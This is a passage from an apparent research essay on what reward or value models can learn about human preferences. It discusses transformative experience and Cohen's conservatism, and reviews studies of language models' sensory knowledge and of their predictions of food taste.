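3. Some of these also change what the person cares about, so she can't foresee what her later self will want.
4. Before the experience, she therefore can't assign the values that the comparison needs.

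For the second step, Paul asks us to describe the colour of the sky without colour words. Metaphor and poetry help only listeners who have already had the right sort of experience. She calls an experience transformative if it satisfies both the second and third steps.

The woman has presumably moved house before, but never out of a home she had lived in for fifty-five years and never as a widow. Paul's argument doesn't favour either home. She says that choosing to remain childless is no more rational than choosing to have a child if the choice rests on imagining what parenthood would be like. Similarly, the woman can't justify staying by imagining how miserable the flat would be.

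Harman (2015), in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony*, replies that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can still choose rationally by relying on what mothers say about its value. Their reports may be biased, because parents are glad that their particular children exist and may not notice that this gladness would be reasonable even if having children had made their own lives worse. Harman accepts that this can distort some reports but thinks it is generally reasonable to trust people about the value of their own lives. People who have moved home can mislead in the same way. A widow who met her second husband in sheltered housing may recommend it even if her first winter there was hard.

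*Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) disputes the fourth step. New experiences resemble old ones, and the resemblances provide partial knowledge, which is often enough to estimate how desirable the new one would be. The woman may once have cleared out her mother's house, or spent two months in hospital away from her own. Decision theory was built for people who don't know what will happen, so she can use it without being certain of the probabilities and values she assigns.

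Suppose 100 widows like her have moved, and 60 say they are glad while 40 are sorry. She can then estimate a 60% chance that she would be glad. But she also needs to know how glad or sorry she would be, and a report like "best thing I ever did" is hard to convert into a quantity. Attachment to a place also depends heavily on the pairing of person and place, as the Colorado students' ratings showed, so the reports of 100 strangers are a rough guide to how she would feel. Paul makes a similar point about asking friends and relatives, who can say what parenthood was like for them but not what it will be like for you.

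The weakest step in Paul's argument is from the claim that a person can't know exactly what an experience will be like to the claim that she can't assign it a value. People often assign rough values to things they only partly understand, and doing so isn't obviously irrational. Paul's critics are least convincing when the experience changes the people who testify about it. Every vampire recommends being a vampire, but becoming one may have changed what they value, so hearing the same recommendation from more vampires doesn't make it more reliable.

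Draft B suggested a trial month in the flat, which avoids some of this problem. Paul accepts that people can simply try a new experience when they can easily undo it. But a month tests practical features such as the shower much better than it tests attachment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that love can transform people gradually, with no single coffee or dinner making the difference. A kitchen can probably change someone in the same gradual way, so after a month the woman could know how well the heating works but still have little idea what the flat might mean to her in ten years.

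A value model has to predict how other people will find their lives, not decide how to live. Reports from people who have had an experience are good evidence for those predictions, even when a reader can't imagine the experience. Paul's argument therefore shows a limit on what the model can know first-hand, but the model's predictions are uncertain only to the extent that the reports are unreliable.

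### Why a better replacement may not do

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a different difficulty, which would remain for someone who had experienced everything. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what has value, "even in the face of replacing it by something of greater value". Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes the central passage, which comes to this:

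1. If an existing thing is valuable in itself, we have reason to regret its destruction as such.
2. Someone who cares only about the amount of value has no such reason, provided the replacement makes up the amount.
3. That person treats the thing as a mere container for value, and so fails to value it properly.

Cohen's example is a fine statue that someone happily destroys to make a slightly better one. He accepts that a sufficiently better replacement can justify giving something up, but thinks we should still regret the loss. He also distinguishes valuing something as the particular thing it is (particular value) from valuing it because of its relation to oneself (personal value). The pear tree has some particular value and a great deal of personal value.

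Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, puts the rule in symbols. Replace x with y only if

y − x > Δ(x)

where x and y stand for how valuable the two things are in themselves, and Δ(x) is the extra value that x has as an existing particular thing. For simplicity, let Δ also cover personal value.

Suppose the general features of the woman's kitchen table, such as size, sturdiness and finish, are worth 10, and Δ is 3 for any table she has lived with. Her daughter offers her a table worth 12. The improvement is 2, which is less than Δ, so she keeps her own. If the new table were worth 14, the improvement would be 4 and she would accept.

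Suppose a value model scores tables by their general features alone. A carpenter makes an exact copy of a woman's table, including the scratches and the wobble. The model has the same inputs for both tables, so it must give them the same score, say 10. If the carpenter then sands a splinter off the copy, the model scores the copy 10.1 and recommends that she swap. Giving more weight to scratches or wobbles won't help, since the copy has those too. But if the model can also take into account that her children did their homework at the original table, it can score the original 13 and leave the copy at 10.1.

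The choices themselves also become confusing if the record leaves out which table she started with. Consider three decisions, all made by Bader's formula:

| Table she has | Table on offer | What she does | Record without the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | Keeps the 10 | 10 beats 12 |
| 12 | 14 | Keeps the 12 | 12 beats 14 |
| 10 | 14 | Takes the 14 | 14 beats 10 |

The choices in the last column form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this because it gives each table one score, and three scores cannot form a cycle. If a developer trains on equal numbers of these choices, the best fit gives all three tables the same score and each option a 50% chance in every choice. The woman looks incoherent, although she has followed one rule throughout. Once the prompt says which table she has, the model can add the extra 3 to that table's score and so score her choice 1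 higher than the alternative in every row. Some of the cyclic preferences that people cite against reward models may have the same cause.

Cohen's argument rules out scores defined only over general features, but a reward model's scores needn't be defined that way. The model scores an answer together with a prompt, and the prompt can mention homework, a husband or a tree. Tests are needed to determine whether existing models give such details any weight.

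Bader thinks the formula shows a flaw in Cohen's theory. It implies that if the woman had taken the 12 by mistake, she should now refuse the 14, even though the 14 was the right choice at the start. It also implies that the new table acquires its own Δ once it exists, so she should dread the exchange beforehand and have nothing to regret afterwards. Bader would rather drop the bonus points and say that existing things have a status we must respect. That may be right as ethics, but dread followed by contentment is a quite believable description of how people feel about moving house, and it fits the research on forecasts.

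The source of the bonus is also disputed. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use the material for an even better *Eve*. Most of us would object. It seems much less objectionable for him to destroy an *Eve* he has only just finished in order to make something better still, even though *Eve* exists as surely as *David* does. They conclude that the bonus comes mostly from a shared history and rather little from mere existence. This makes the bonus easier for a text-trained value model to represent, because people can write a history down.

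Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, considers how someone who always wants to maximise value could accept such cases. The maximiser can include historical significance when adding up an old building's value. If we insist that the new building is worth exactly as much, history included, and still feel we should keep the old one, the maximiser will answer that we are implicitly rating the old one higher. Sass thinks a preference for preservation may survive this reply. The disagreement changes little for someone building a value model, since the model needs to take the history into account on either view.

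Cohen's reasoning applies much better to place-bound goods than to embodied ones. Nebel points out that nobody has reason to keep a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available. The woman can leave a lukewarm bath for a more pleasant one without regret. People may still care about a kind of pleasure, and Nebel allows that losing one kind altogether would be regrettable even if stronger pleasures replaced it. That seems to fit a Colombian who misses ajiaco and would be happy with any good bowl of it. Nebel also notes that Cohen's principle favours whatever exists now, including a poor substitute for something we have lost. For example, it gives someone whose house has burned down a reason to keep their rented flat.

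The largest gap in Cohen's case is that he doesn't specify the size of Δ. He argues only that it is more than zero and that a good enough replacement can outweigh it. A model that gave the kitchen table a bonus of 0.01 would satisfy his principle as written and still badly underweight the table. Sceptics also suspect that part of Δ is status quo bias, the general tendency to prefer whatever one already has.

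### Whether weighing requires acquaintance

According to Nebel, Samuel Scheffler does tie valuing to first-hand experience. He holds that valuing something involves attachment to it, and that attachment requires acquaintance. In this sense, the woman can't yet value the flat, and a language model presumably can't value anyone's kitchen.

Nebel finds the requirement too strong, since people value parts of their heritage that vanished before they were born. He also thinks we have reasons to protect things we don't value ourselves, such as opera, Christianity, Slavic literature and other people's children. The daughter is in this position, since she has no attachment to the house but can see that her mother does, and she acts on that.

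However, she could do this because she had watched her mother. A person can give a good due weight without having experienced it, but she needs evidence from someone who has. A 26-year-old rater who has moved between rented flats five times can read drafts A and B carefully and still be guessing at the loss. Harman would advise her to ask people who have been through it. If she doesn't, a reward model could predict her choices perfectly and still give the widow's loss the wrong weight. How often this happens depends on how often people who have left a home of many years choose differently between such drafts from people who haven't.

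## How much of sensory experience can be learned from text?

Budd's listener could understand a report about a green door because he had already seen green things. People born blind haven't, and John Locke thought no explanation could make them understand colour. If he was right, a language model is unlikely to learn about warmth or flavour from text. But psychologists have since found that blind people know much more about colour than Locke expected.

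### What blind people know about colour

People who have never seen know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. They can also work out things about colour that nobody has told them. Barratt, a writer for the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which blind people made inferences about the colours of new objects from their category alone, and reasoned much as sighted people did. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people estimated how many colours various objects would have. Both groups estimated more colours for objects such as fairytale books and fruit candies, where colour serves a purpose, than for objects such as instruction manuals and painkillers.

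Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, compared 17 people who went blind early in life, 12 of them at birth, with 17 sighted people of similar age and education. Everyone rated 100 Dutch nouns from 0 to 5 for how strongly people experience each thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The blind participants' ratings for sight averaged 4.09 and the sighted participants' 4.36, a difference that could easily be chance, though a study this small could also have missed a real difference of that size. The blind participants gave clearly higher ratings for touch, 3.35 against 2.74. The instructions asked about people in general, but the raters evidently drew partly on their own bodily experience.

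Blind people's knowledge has gaps too. Speed and colleagues review a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears larger than cows. In another, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but ignored colour when sorting them into groups, a human example of having information without using it. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that early-blind people share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

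Language can teach people a lot about a sense they lack. But blind people can also draw on their other senses, so one who has burned a finger can connect the phrase "red hot" to that experience. A text-trained language model has no sensory experience to draw on.

### How sentences carry colour

Some of what blind people know about colour must come from explicit statements, such as "bananas are yellow". In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, Van Paridon and Lupyan found that a surprising amount can come from sentences that don't state anything about colour.

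They started from a study in which 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people placed nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe, and they added 130 sighted students. The blind participants agreed with one another somewhat less than the sighted did, but the two groups' answers were remarkably similar. The researchers then trained a *word embedding*, a simple language model that gives each word a list of numbers, on a large collection of American fiction. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. To find where blue falls between cold and hot, they calculated

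cos(hot − cold, blue)

Subtracting the list of numbers for "cold" from the list for "hot" gives a direction, and the cosine measures how closely "blue" aligns with it, from −1 (towards cold) to 1 (towards hot). Real embeddings use long lists, but this example uses two numbers per word. If hot is (3, 1) and cold is (−1, 1), the direction is (4, 0). If red is (2, 1) and blue is (−1, 2), red scores 0.89 and blue scores −0.45, so the model would associate red with hot and blue with cold.

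These scores, from a model trained on novels and stories, predicted where people put the colours, with a standardised effect of 0.40 for sighted participants and 0.33 for blind participants.

The model learned that blue goes with cold mostly because both words appear near "ice". It didn't need sentences such as "His lips were blue with cold". When van Paridon and Lupyan deleted every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, about 1% of the text, and trained the model again, it did about as well as before. They then asked 100 other students to name something they associated with both words of a pair, such as ice for blue and cold, or a banana for yellow and ripe. Deleting the sentences that contained the common answers removed 31% of the text and made the predictions much worse. The loss of text can't fully explain this, because a different rule that removed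 80% of the text did less damage. One of the sentences that moved blue furthest towards cold describes seaside air with "both a fishy and a piney sniff to it" and doesn't contain the word "blue".

*Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) also found these associations in the statistics of language. This weakens Tuan's argument that the sensations through which we know our homes stay private. A writer who mentions steamed-up windows and a cat asleep by the stove conveys that the kitchen is warm, even if she doesn't say so. But learning from these statistics requires repetition. A model can learn that ice is cold because many people write about ice and it is cold for all of them, whereas hardly anyone has written about the woman's pear tree.

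A model that learns from common associations may also struggle when the wording is new. *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?*, a Neuroscience News article, describes a 2025 study in which ChatGPT often gave human-like answers about colour metaphors but failed more often on unfamiliar ones, such as "the meeting made him burgundy".

### Similarity judgements in six modalities

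Large language models learn from far more text than that embedding did. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, used three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to estimate how much perceptual information text contains. A prompt described two stimuli, for example by their colour codes, and asked how similar they were on a scale from 0 to 1. It also gave three human ratings of other pairs as examples. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and correlated the averages with human data. These were the highest correlations:

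| Modality | Stimuli | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | Recorded speech sounds | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The models did best where numbers can specify the stimulus, as with pitch, loudness and colour. Some of that success may be closer to arithmetic than to hearing, but the models weren't only subtracting one number from another. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as unusually similar, and the models' similarity ratings also rose sharply at exactly that interval. The models could have learned this from the many texts about octaves.

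The lower correlations are harder to interpret because human judgements are noisy. For consonants, judgements from two halves of the human panel correlated at only 0.46, so GPT-4's 0.57 is about as good as anyone could expect. Marjieh and colleagues had no such benchmark for taste, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.54 and 1 is due to the models rather than to noise in the human judgements.

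The taste data come from an older experiment in which people tried to identify ten flavours, including salt, sugar, an artificial sweetener, MSG and bitter quinine. Two flavours count as similar if people often mistake one for the other:

similarity = √( p(x called y) × p(y called x) / ( p(x called x) × p(y called y) ) )

Suppose people call sugar "sweetener" 20% of the time and identify it correctly 70% of the time, and call sweetener "sugar" 30% of the time and identify it correctly 60% of the time. The similarity is √((0.2 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.6)), or about 0.38. To do well on this test, a model needs to know that sweetener tastes more like sugar than like quinine. That is a very small part of what a person knows about taste if she can tell her grandmother's soup from a neighbour's, and it doesn't include how much anyone likes each taste. Later benchmarks test food and smell more directly.

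Marjieh and colleagues also had GPT-4 name 330 colour chips in English and Russian. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 distinguished them when answering in Russian. In English it overused "turquoise", which was its most common name for 46 chips but people's most common name for only 15. All three models are now several generations old, so these figures are out of date, but they set a minimum for what a model can learn from text.

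### Sensorimotor norms

Ten flavours and twelve instruments cover very little of what people experience. For ordinary vocabulary, psychologists have collected *sensorimotor norms*, which are people's ratings of how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each sense and each part of the body. The largest English set, the Lancaster Norms, contains ratings of about 40,000 words by 3,500 people. It covers six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell, and interoception, or sensation inside the body) and actions with five parts of the body (foot and leg, hand and arm, mouth and throat, torso, and the rest of the head).

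In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested four models against these norms and the Glasgow Norms, in which 829 people rated words on seven more general dimensions, such as how pleasant, exciting, concrete or easy to imagine each thing is. The two sets share 4,442 words. The models, all from 2023, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each model received nearly the same instructions as the human raters and rated the words four times. When asked how strongly they experienced a word through the senses, the models replied that they had no biological body, so the researchers asked what "human beings experience", much as Speed and colleagues did with their blind participants.

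People disagree about these ratings, so a fair test compares a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. For each dimension, Xu and colleagues correlated one person's ratings with another's, and each model's ratings with one person's. The models' agreement with people was not reliably lower than people's agreement with each other in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general dimensions (seven dimensions for each of four models), 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on parts of the body.

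The decline is steep, but GPT-4 accounts for all six successes on the senses and the body. It had no meaningful shortfall for sight, touch, taste or interoception, a small one for smell and a large one for hearing. The other three models fell short on every sense. The paper's title describes those three models well, but GPT-4, the best of them, was already about as good as another person at judging which words involve taste. Matching another person is a modest standard, since two raters often disagree.

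In a separate analysis, Xu and colleagues calculated the distances between words from all the sensory ratings at once. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is much more like noodles than like roses once we also consider look and taste. They did the same for the general and the motor ratings, then correlated each model's distances with each person's. For the OpenAI models, the sensory correlation was only about 0.02 below the general one, while the motor correlation was about 0.21 below it. For the Google models, the sensory and motor correlations were both more than 0.2 below the general one.

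Movement was therefore the most consistent weakness. The researchers suggest that people seldom describe how their bodies move, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The woman of 82 might recognise the first explanation, since people rarely write down how they reach for a drawer in the dark. But the norms concern the meanings of words, and a model could correctly rate how much "drawer" involves the hands and arms without representing anything about what it is like to find one by feel.

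The closest thing to value in either set of norms is valence, which is how good or bad people rate the thing a word stands for. GPT-3.5's valence ratings correlated with people's at 0.90, and GPT-4's at 0.93. These correlations make it implausible that models lack a general idea of what people find pleasant. But they don't measure what a model would do when someone has to give up one pleasant thing for another, or when "kitchen" means a particular kitchen.

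In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting text alone. They gave Llama 3 70B, an open model, written definitions and asked it for the word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 worked examples, it got about 89% exactly right. They then used its internal representations of these concepts to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out after seeing pictures. The predictions were right about 52% of the time, compared with 43% for an older word embedding and 33% for guessing. These results are compatible with the weak motor ratings, because a model can learn how things relate to one another, often well enough to guess which picture looks out of place, and still misjudge how much a given word involves the legs.

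### Whether pictures help

If text leaves gaps, other kinds of training data might fill them. Xu and colleagues looked for an effect of images by comparing GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from both images and text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which learned only from text. In human ratings, some dimensions are more closely related to sight than others; ease of imagining correlates with sight at 0.69, and taste at about 0.01. If images were responsible for GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, the dimensions closest to sight should have improved most, and they did. A dimension's closeness to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models, and about 26% between the Google models.

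An earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports that the correlation with human ratings of sight rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, and the correlation for ease of imagining rose from 0.26 to 0.91. The researchers also repeated the analysis with other dimensions in place of sight and found weaker patterns, which makes a chance result less likely.

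Even so, the evidence that training on pictures helped GPT-4 is weak. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained either model. GPT-3.5 scored only 0.26 on ease of imagining but 0.71 on concreteness, a closely related quality, so the low score may reflect trouble with the question more than a lack of training on pictures. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the older models was about the same for colour as for pitch and taste, where pictures should hardly help. Xu and colleagues themselves report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model trained only on text, did about as well as GPT-4.

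Current models also misread some pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

### Rating on request and listing freely

Norms test what a model can do when asked about a particular sense, but not whether it would think of the senses without being asked. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested both in 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models in early 2026.

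For the free test, Chlapanis and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people read an abstract noun and write the first four things that come to mind. For "sympathy", these might be "hug, friends, joy, sun". A coder then sorts the answers into four groups: things people sense or do, emotions and other internal states, social situations, and mere verbal associations. The researchers had language models answer for 293 nouns and used another language model as the coder. When two of the researchers recoded a sample by hand, the results barely changed. For each group, they calculated the share of each word's answers that fell into it, then correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average correlation of 0.38 over the four groups, while two panels of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a similar experiment with different words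 and categories, the best model reached 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people.

The language models' main shortfall was in answers about emotion. About 32.5% of people's answers concerned emotions or other internal states, compared with 13.5% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Verbal associations made up 26% of people's answers and between 45% and 48% of these models'. The models gave sensory and bodily answers about as often as people did, but tended to give them for different words, so the correlation for that group was also low, between 0.20 and 0.33 for these three models.

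If this carried over to advice, an assistant might mention the cold bathroom without prompting and leave out the grief. But four words about "sympathy" are weak evidence for that. Soup and kitchens are also concrete, and the models did better on concrete nouns, where the best model reached 0.53 against a human figure of 0.92.

Simple changes to the prompt didn't close the gap. When the researchers asked for twelve answers instead of four, in case emotions came later, the models' share of internal states was still at most about half the human share. Asking the three leading models to recall moments when they had "personally experienced" the word made all three models' answers less like people's. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would associate with the word raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 but didn't improve GPT-5.4's.

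The same models did far better when the researchers named the dimension. In this test, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The ratings from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correlated with people's ratings at 0.76, while two panels of people would correlate with each other at about 0.87. On the 93 nouns and three categories that both tests included, the models averaged 78% of the human figure when rating and 32% when listing. This is good evidence that the models have much of the information but don't use it when listing.

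An average over 14 dimensions hides a great deal, however. The appendices to the paper give separate results for the five sensory dimensions and for the one motor dimension, which asks about self-motion:

| Model | Rating, senses | Rating, motion | Free listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
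| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The leading models rate the senses about as people do, so the broad weakness of 2023 has gone. In the main text, Chlapanis and colleagues describe sensory ratings as far below the human level, in agreement with Xu and colleagues, but that passage concerns only the two smallest Gemma models. Six of the 21 models did badly: the two small Gemmas, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 4B, and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen 3-VL, which also takes images. All have 12 billion parameters or fewer. Size isn't everything, since Qwen 3 8B reached 0.81 while its image-reading counterpart reached only 0.30. (Seeing pictures evidently didn't help that one, though the two may differ in other ways.)

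Model size matters here because developers build some reward models from small base models. Even if the largest assistants can accurately rate how strongly a word evokes taste, the reward model that scores their answers may not be able to. Researchers have also tried fine-tuning models on sensory ratings.

The results for motion are odder. Larger models often did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rated the senses almost perfectly, scored 0.12. A stronger model seems unlikely to have learned less about movement than Gemma 3 12B. Motion was measured on a single dimension with a short question, so the stronger models may have interpreted "self-motion" differently from the human raters. Xu and colleagues' results for five parts of the body are better evidence of a motor weakness, but they come from older models.

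### Information inside the model

A model might give a poor rating even if it represents the relevant information internally, because it might not use that information in its answer. Chlapanis and colleagues examined the internal states of Gemma 3 4B and 12B with *sparse autoencoders*. At each word, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers in which many meanings overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few active *features* out of thousands, and people can often recognise what a feature responds to.

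The researchers began with 425 nouns that were strongly sensory, emotional, social or abstract. They had another model write ten sentences ending in each noun, deleted the noun, and recorded which features were active in Gemma at the point where the noun would come next. They kept features that responded to at least five nouns from one group, then measured how active these features were for the 751 rated nouns and compared the results with people's ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation with people's ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8, including for senses on which the models' own ratings were poor.

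Picking the best of many features inflates the correlation, but not by much. With 751 nouns, even the best of ten thousand unrelated features would usually reach a correlation of only about 0.15 by chance. It is less certain what each feature represents. One of the sensory features in Gemma 3 4B, with a correlation of 0.58, seems to respond to edible things. A feature that only detected food would track human ratings of taste quite well, even if it contained no information about flavour except that food has some. When the researchers forced a sensory feature to stay highly active, the share of sensory answers in free listing rose by about five percentage points, so such features do affect what the model writes.

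A reward model might contain a similar feature for taste and still give it almost no weight in the score.

Models can rate emotions but list few of them, and the training that turns a base model into an assistant may be the reason. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two base models with their assistant versions, using identical prompts with three worked examples. The correlation with people was 0.41 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 0.37 for the assistant version. For Qwen 3 8B, it was 0.45 for the base version and 0.36 for the assistant. Internal states made up 24% of the base version's answers and 17% of the assistant's for Gemma, and 22.5% and 18% for Qwen. They made up 32.5% of people's answers, so the base models already fell well short. The base models also overproduced verbal associations about as much as the assistants did, or more.

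Later training may therefore account for part of the missing emotion, but the evidence comes from only two small models. Base models also copy their examples more readily. When the researchers chose examples that emphasised one kind of answer, the base models shifted towards it by six to eight percentage points and the assistants by three to four. The comparison also doesn't isolate preference training, because developers turn a base model into an assistant in several steps and often don't disclose them.

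## Can language models predict what people like to taste and smell?

The leading language models can judge how strongly the word "soup" evokes taste about as well as people can, but that doesn't tell us which of two soups people will prefer, which is closer to what a value model has to predict. Several research teams have compared models' predictions with the reports of people who ate the food, smelled the scent or looked at the photograph. In the largest tasting study, the best system did about as well as one ordinary taster, which is a modest result because ordinary tasters barely agree with one another.

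### A tasting panel for plant-based food

The nonprofit NECTAR runs blind tastings of plant-based meat and dairy products in the United States. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) turns the results into a test for AI systems. The data include more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 foods in 24 categories, such as burgers, bacon, butter and yogurt. For each of the 935 pairs of products in the same category, a system has to pick the one that tasters found more similar to the animal product.

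A system could do well on this test and still misjudge which products people enjoy, because the test is about similarity rather than liking. The researchers chose similarity because earlier work links it to liking, but someone who no longer likes cow's milk may prefer the oat milk that resembles it least.

The best system ranks foods by a weighted sum of two models' outputs. The first model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares the ingredient lists and photographs of two foods and picks one. The second is a much smaller supervised model trained on the panel's ratings of all the products except the one under test. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as a reward model does, but it scores foods instead of written answers, using their ingredients, nutrition, appearance and chemical composition.

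On the pairs that individual tasters had rated, this system agreed with the panel's average 66.1% of the time, while the median taster agreed with the average of the other tasters 65.0% of the time. This is a tie, because the system's 95% confidence interval (60.4% to 71.6%) includes the median taster's score. On all 935 pairs, the system scored 68.3%, compared with 65.4% for Gemini alone and 61.0% for the supervised model alone.

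No system could be expected to reach 100%, because a different set of tasters would have produced a slightly different average. Thomas and colleagues estimated the ceiling at about 82.5%, based on how closely the rankings from two halves of the panel matched. Random guessing would score 50%, so the best system got about halfway from there to the ceiling.

The median taster is an odd benchmark for a language model, though, because tasters report which burger seems beefier to them and don't try to guess what everyone else will say. A food scientist who tried to predict the panel's answers from the same labels and photographs would be a fairer comparison, but the researchers have not yet tested one.

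The tasters' disagreement matters more for value models than the tie does. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was only 0.077. Two tasters picked at random put a pair of products in the same order 54.7% of the time. The panel's average is still fairly stable because averaging many ratings cancels out much of the disagreement. But even a system that predicted this average exactly would agree with the median taster on only about 65% of pairs. A pooled reward could therefore match the average very closely and still predict an individual's preferences poorly. The benchmark can't show how much of the disagreement comes from real differences in palate rather than careless or inconsistent rating.

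### What the system used, and whether it remembered

Gemini had some success with text alone, scoring 60.7% from ingredient lists. It scored 58.9% from photographs and 65.4% from both. Adding nutrition facts to both lowered the score to 62.5%. The confidence intervals for all these scores overlap, so adding photographs to the ingredient lists may have helped by less than the measured 4.7 points.

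Detailed chemistry didn't help much either. The larger system ranked foods about equally well with each of three models that classify single molecules as sweet, bitter, sour, umami or undefined, with accuracies from 84% to 90%. Knowing which molecules taste sweet seems to help little in predicting whether a nugget resembles chicken.

Gemini might also have recognised the products and recalled their reputations. In its written reasoning it identified a specific product in 12.5% of pairs, but it was not reliably more accurate on those pairs. The researchers then ran the test twice in one session, once with the usual instructions and once with an instruction to reason only from composition and appearance. Under the second instruction, Gemini mentioned brands in 1.7% of pairs, down from 10.8%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 63.9% to 63.4%.

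The dates also make simple memorisation less likely. NECTAR announced its best dairy-free products after Google released the model, and its best plant-based meats after the model's training data ended. The researchers acknowledge that a model can still use a product's reputation without mentioning it. But if Gemini had been repeating the published results, it should have done much better than 65%.

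Accuracy varied widely between foods. The combined system ordered 83% of milk pairs correctly but only 33% of nugget pairs. The nugget result is worse than guessing, though with ten kinds of nugget it could be due to chance. Milk supplies 153 of the 935 pairs, and if every category counts equally, the system's overall score falls from 68.3% to 64.1%.

Even for milk, the system ranked the panel's favourite imitation ninth out of 18. The top of the ranking matters to a developer who uses a value model to pick the best answer, or to a food company that uses one to pick a recipe. Across all categories, the system put the right product first 29% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing.

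### Predicting what tasters liked

An earlier study with the same lead author, *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* (Thomas, Yee and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models could predict liking. It gave six models the ingredients and nutrition facts of two plant-based meats and asked which product American omnivores would rate higher. It used only the 495 comparisons in which the panel's ratings differed significantly.

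They also made predictions with simple nutrition formulas. For example, they predicted that the product with more protein would taste meatier and the one with more salt would taste saltier. For overall satisfaction and willingness to buy, the formula averaged fat and salt. The table shows the share of comparisons each method got right.

| What the tasters rated | Best of six models | Worst of six models | Nutrition formula |
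|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 64% | 38% | 73% |
| Willingness to buy | 65% | 29% | 61% |
| Meatiness | 66% | 51% | 48% |
| Greasiness | 74% | 58% | 69% |
| Juiciness | 64% | 51% | 71% |
| Sweetness | 64% | 36% | 75% |
| Saltiness | 75% | 57% | 73% |
| All comparisons | 64% | 52% | 67% |

The best model overall, OpenAI's o1-preview, did no better than the formulas. On satisfaction, a simple rule that more fat and salt make food more satisfying beat every model. The models were somewhat better at judging descriptive qualities, such as greasiness and saltiness, than at predicting whether people enjoyed a food. Each of the seven rows for a single quality is based on only 28 to 103 pairs, so differences of a few points in those rows mean little. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

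The same models did better at predicting choices between written recipes. Thomas and colleagues assembled 500 pairs of recipes from Food.com that had similar ingredients but clearly different ratings. GPT-4o picked the higher-rated recipe 64% of the time, and 85% of the time among the quarter of pairs with the largest rating gaps. In a separate experiment, people ordered from a written menu without eating anything. Given only the names of two dishes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted with 73% accuracy which one people would order more often.

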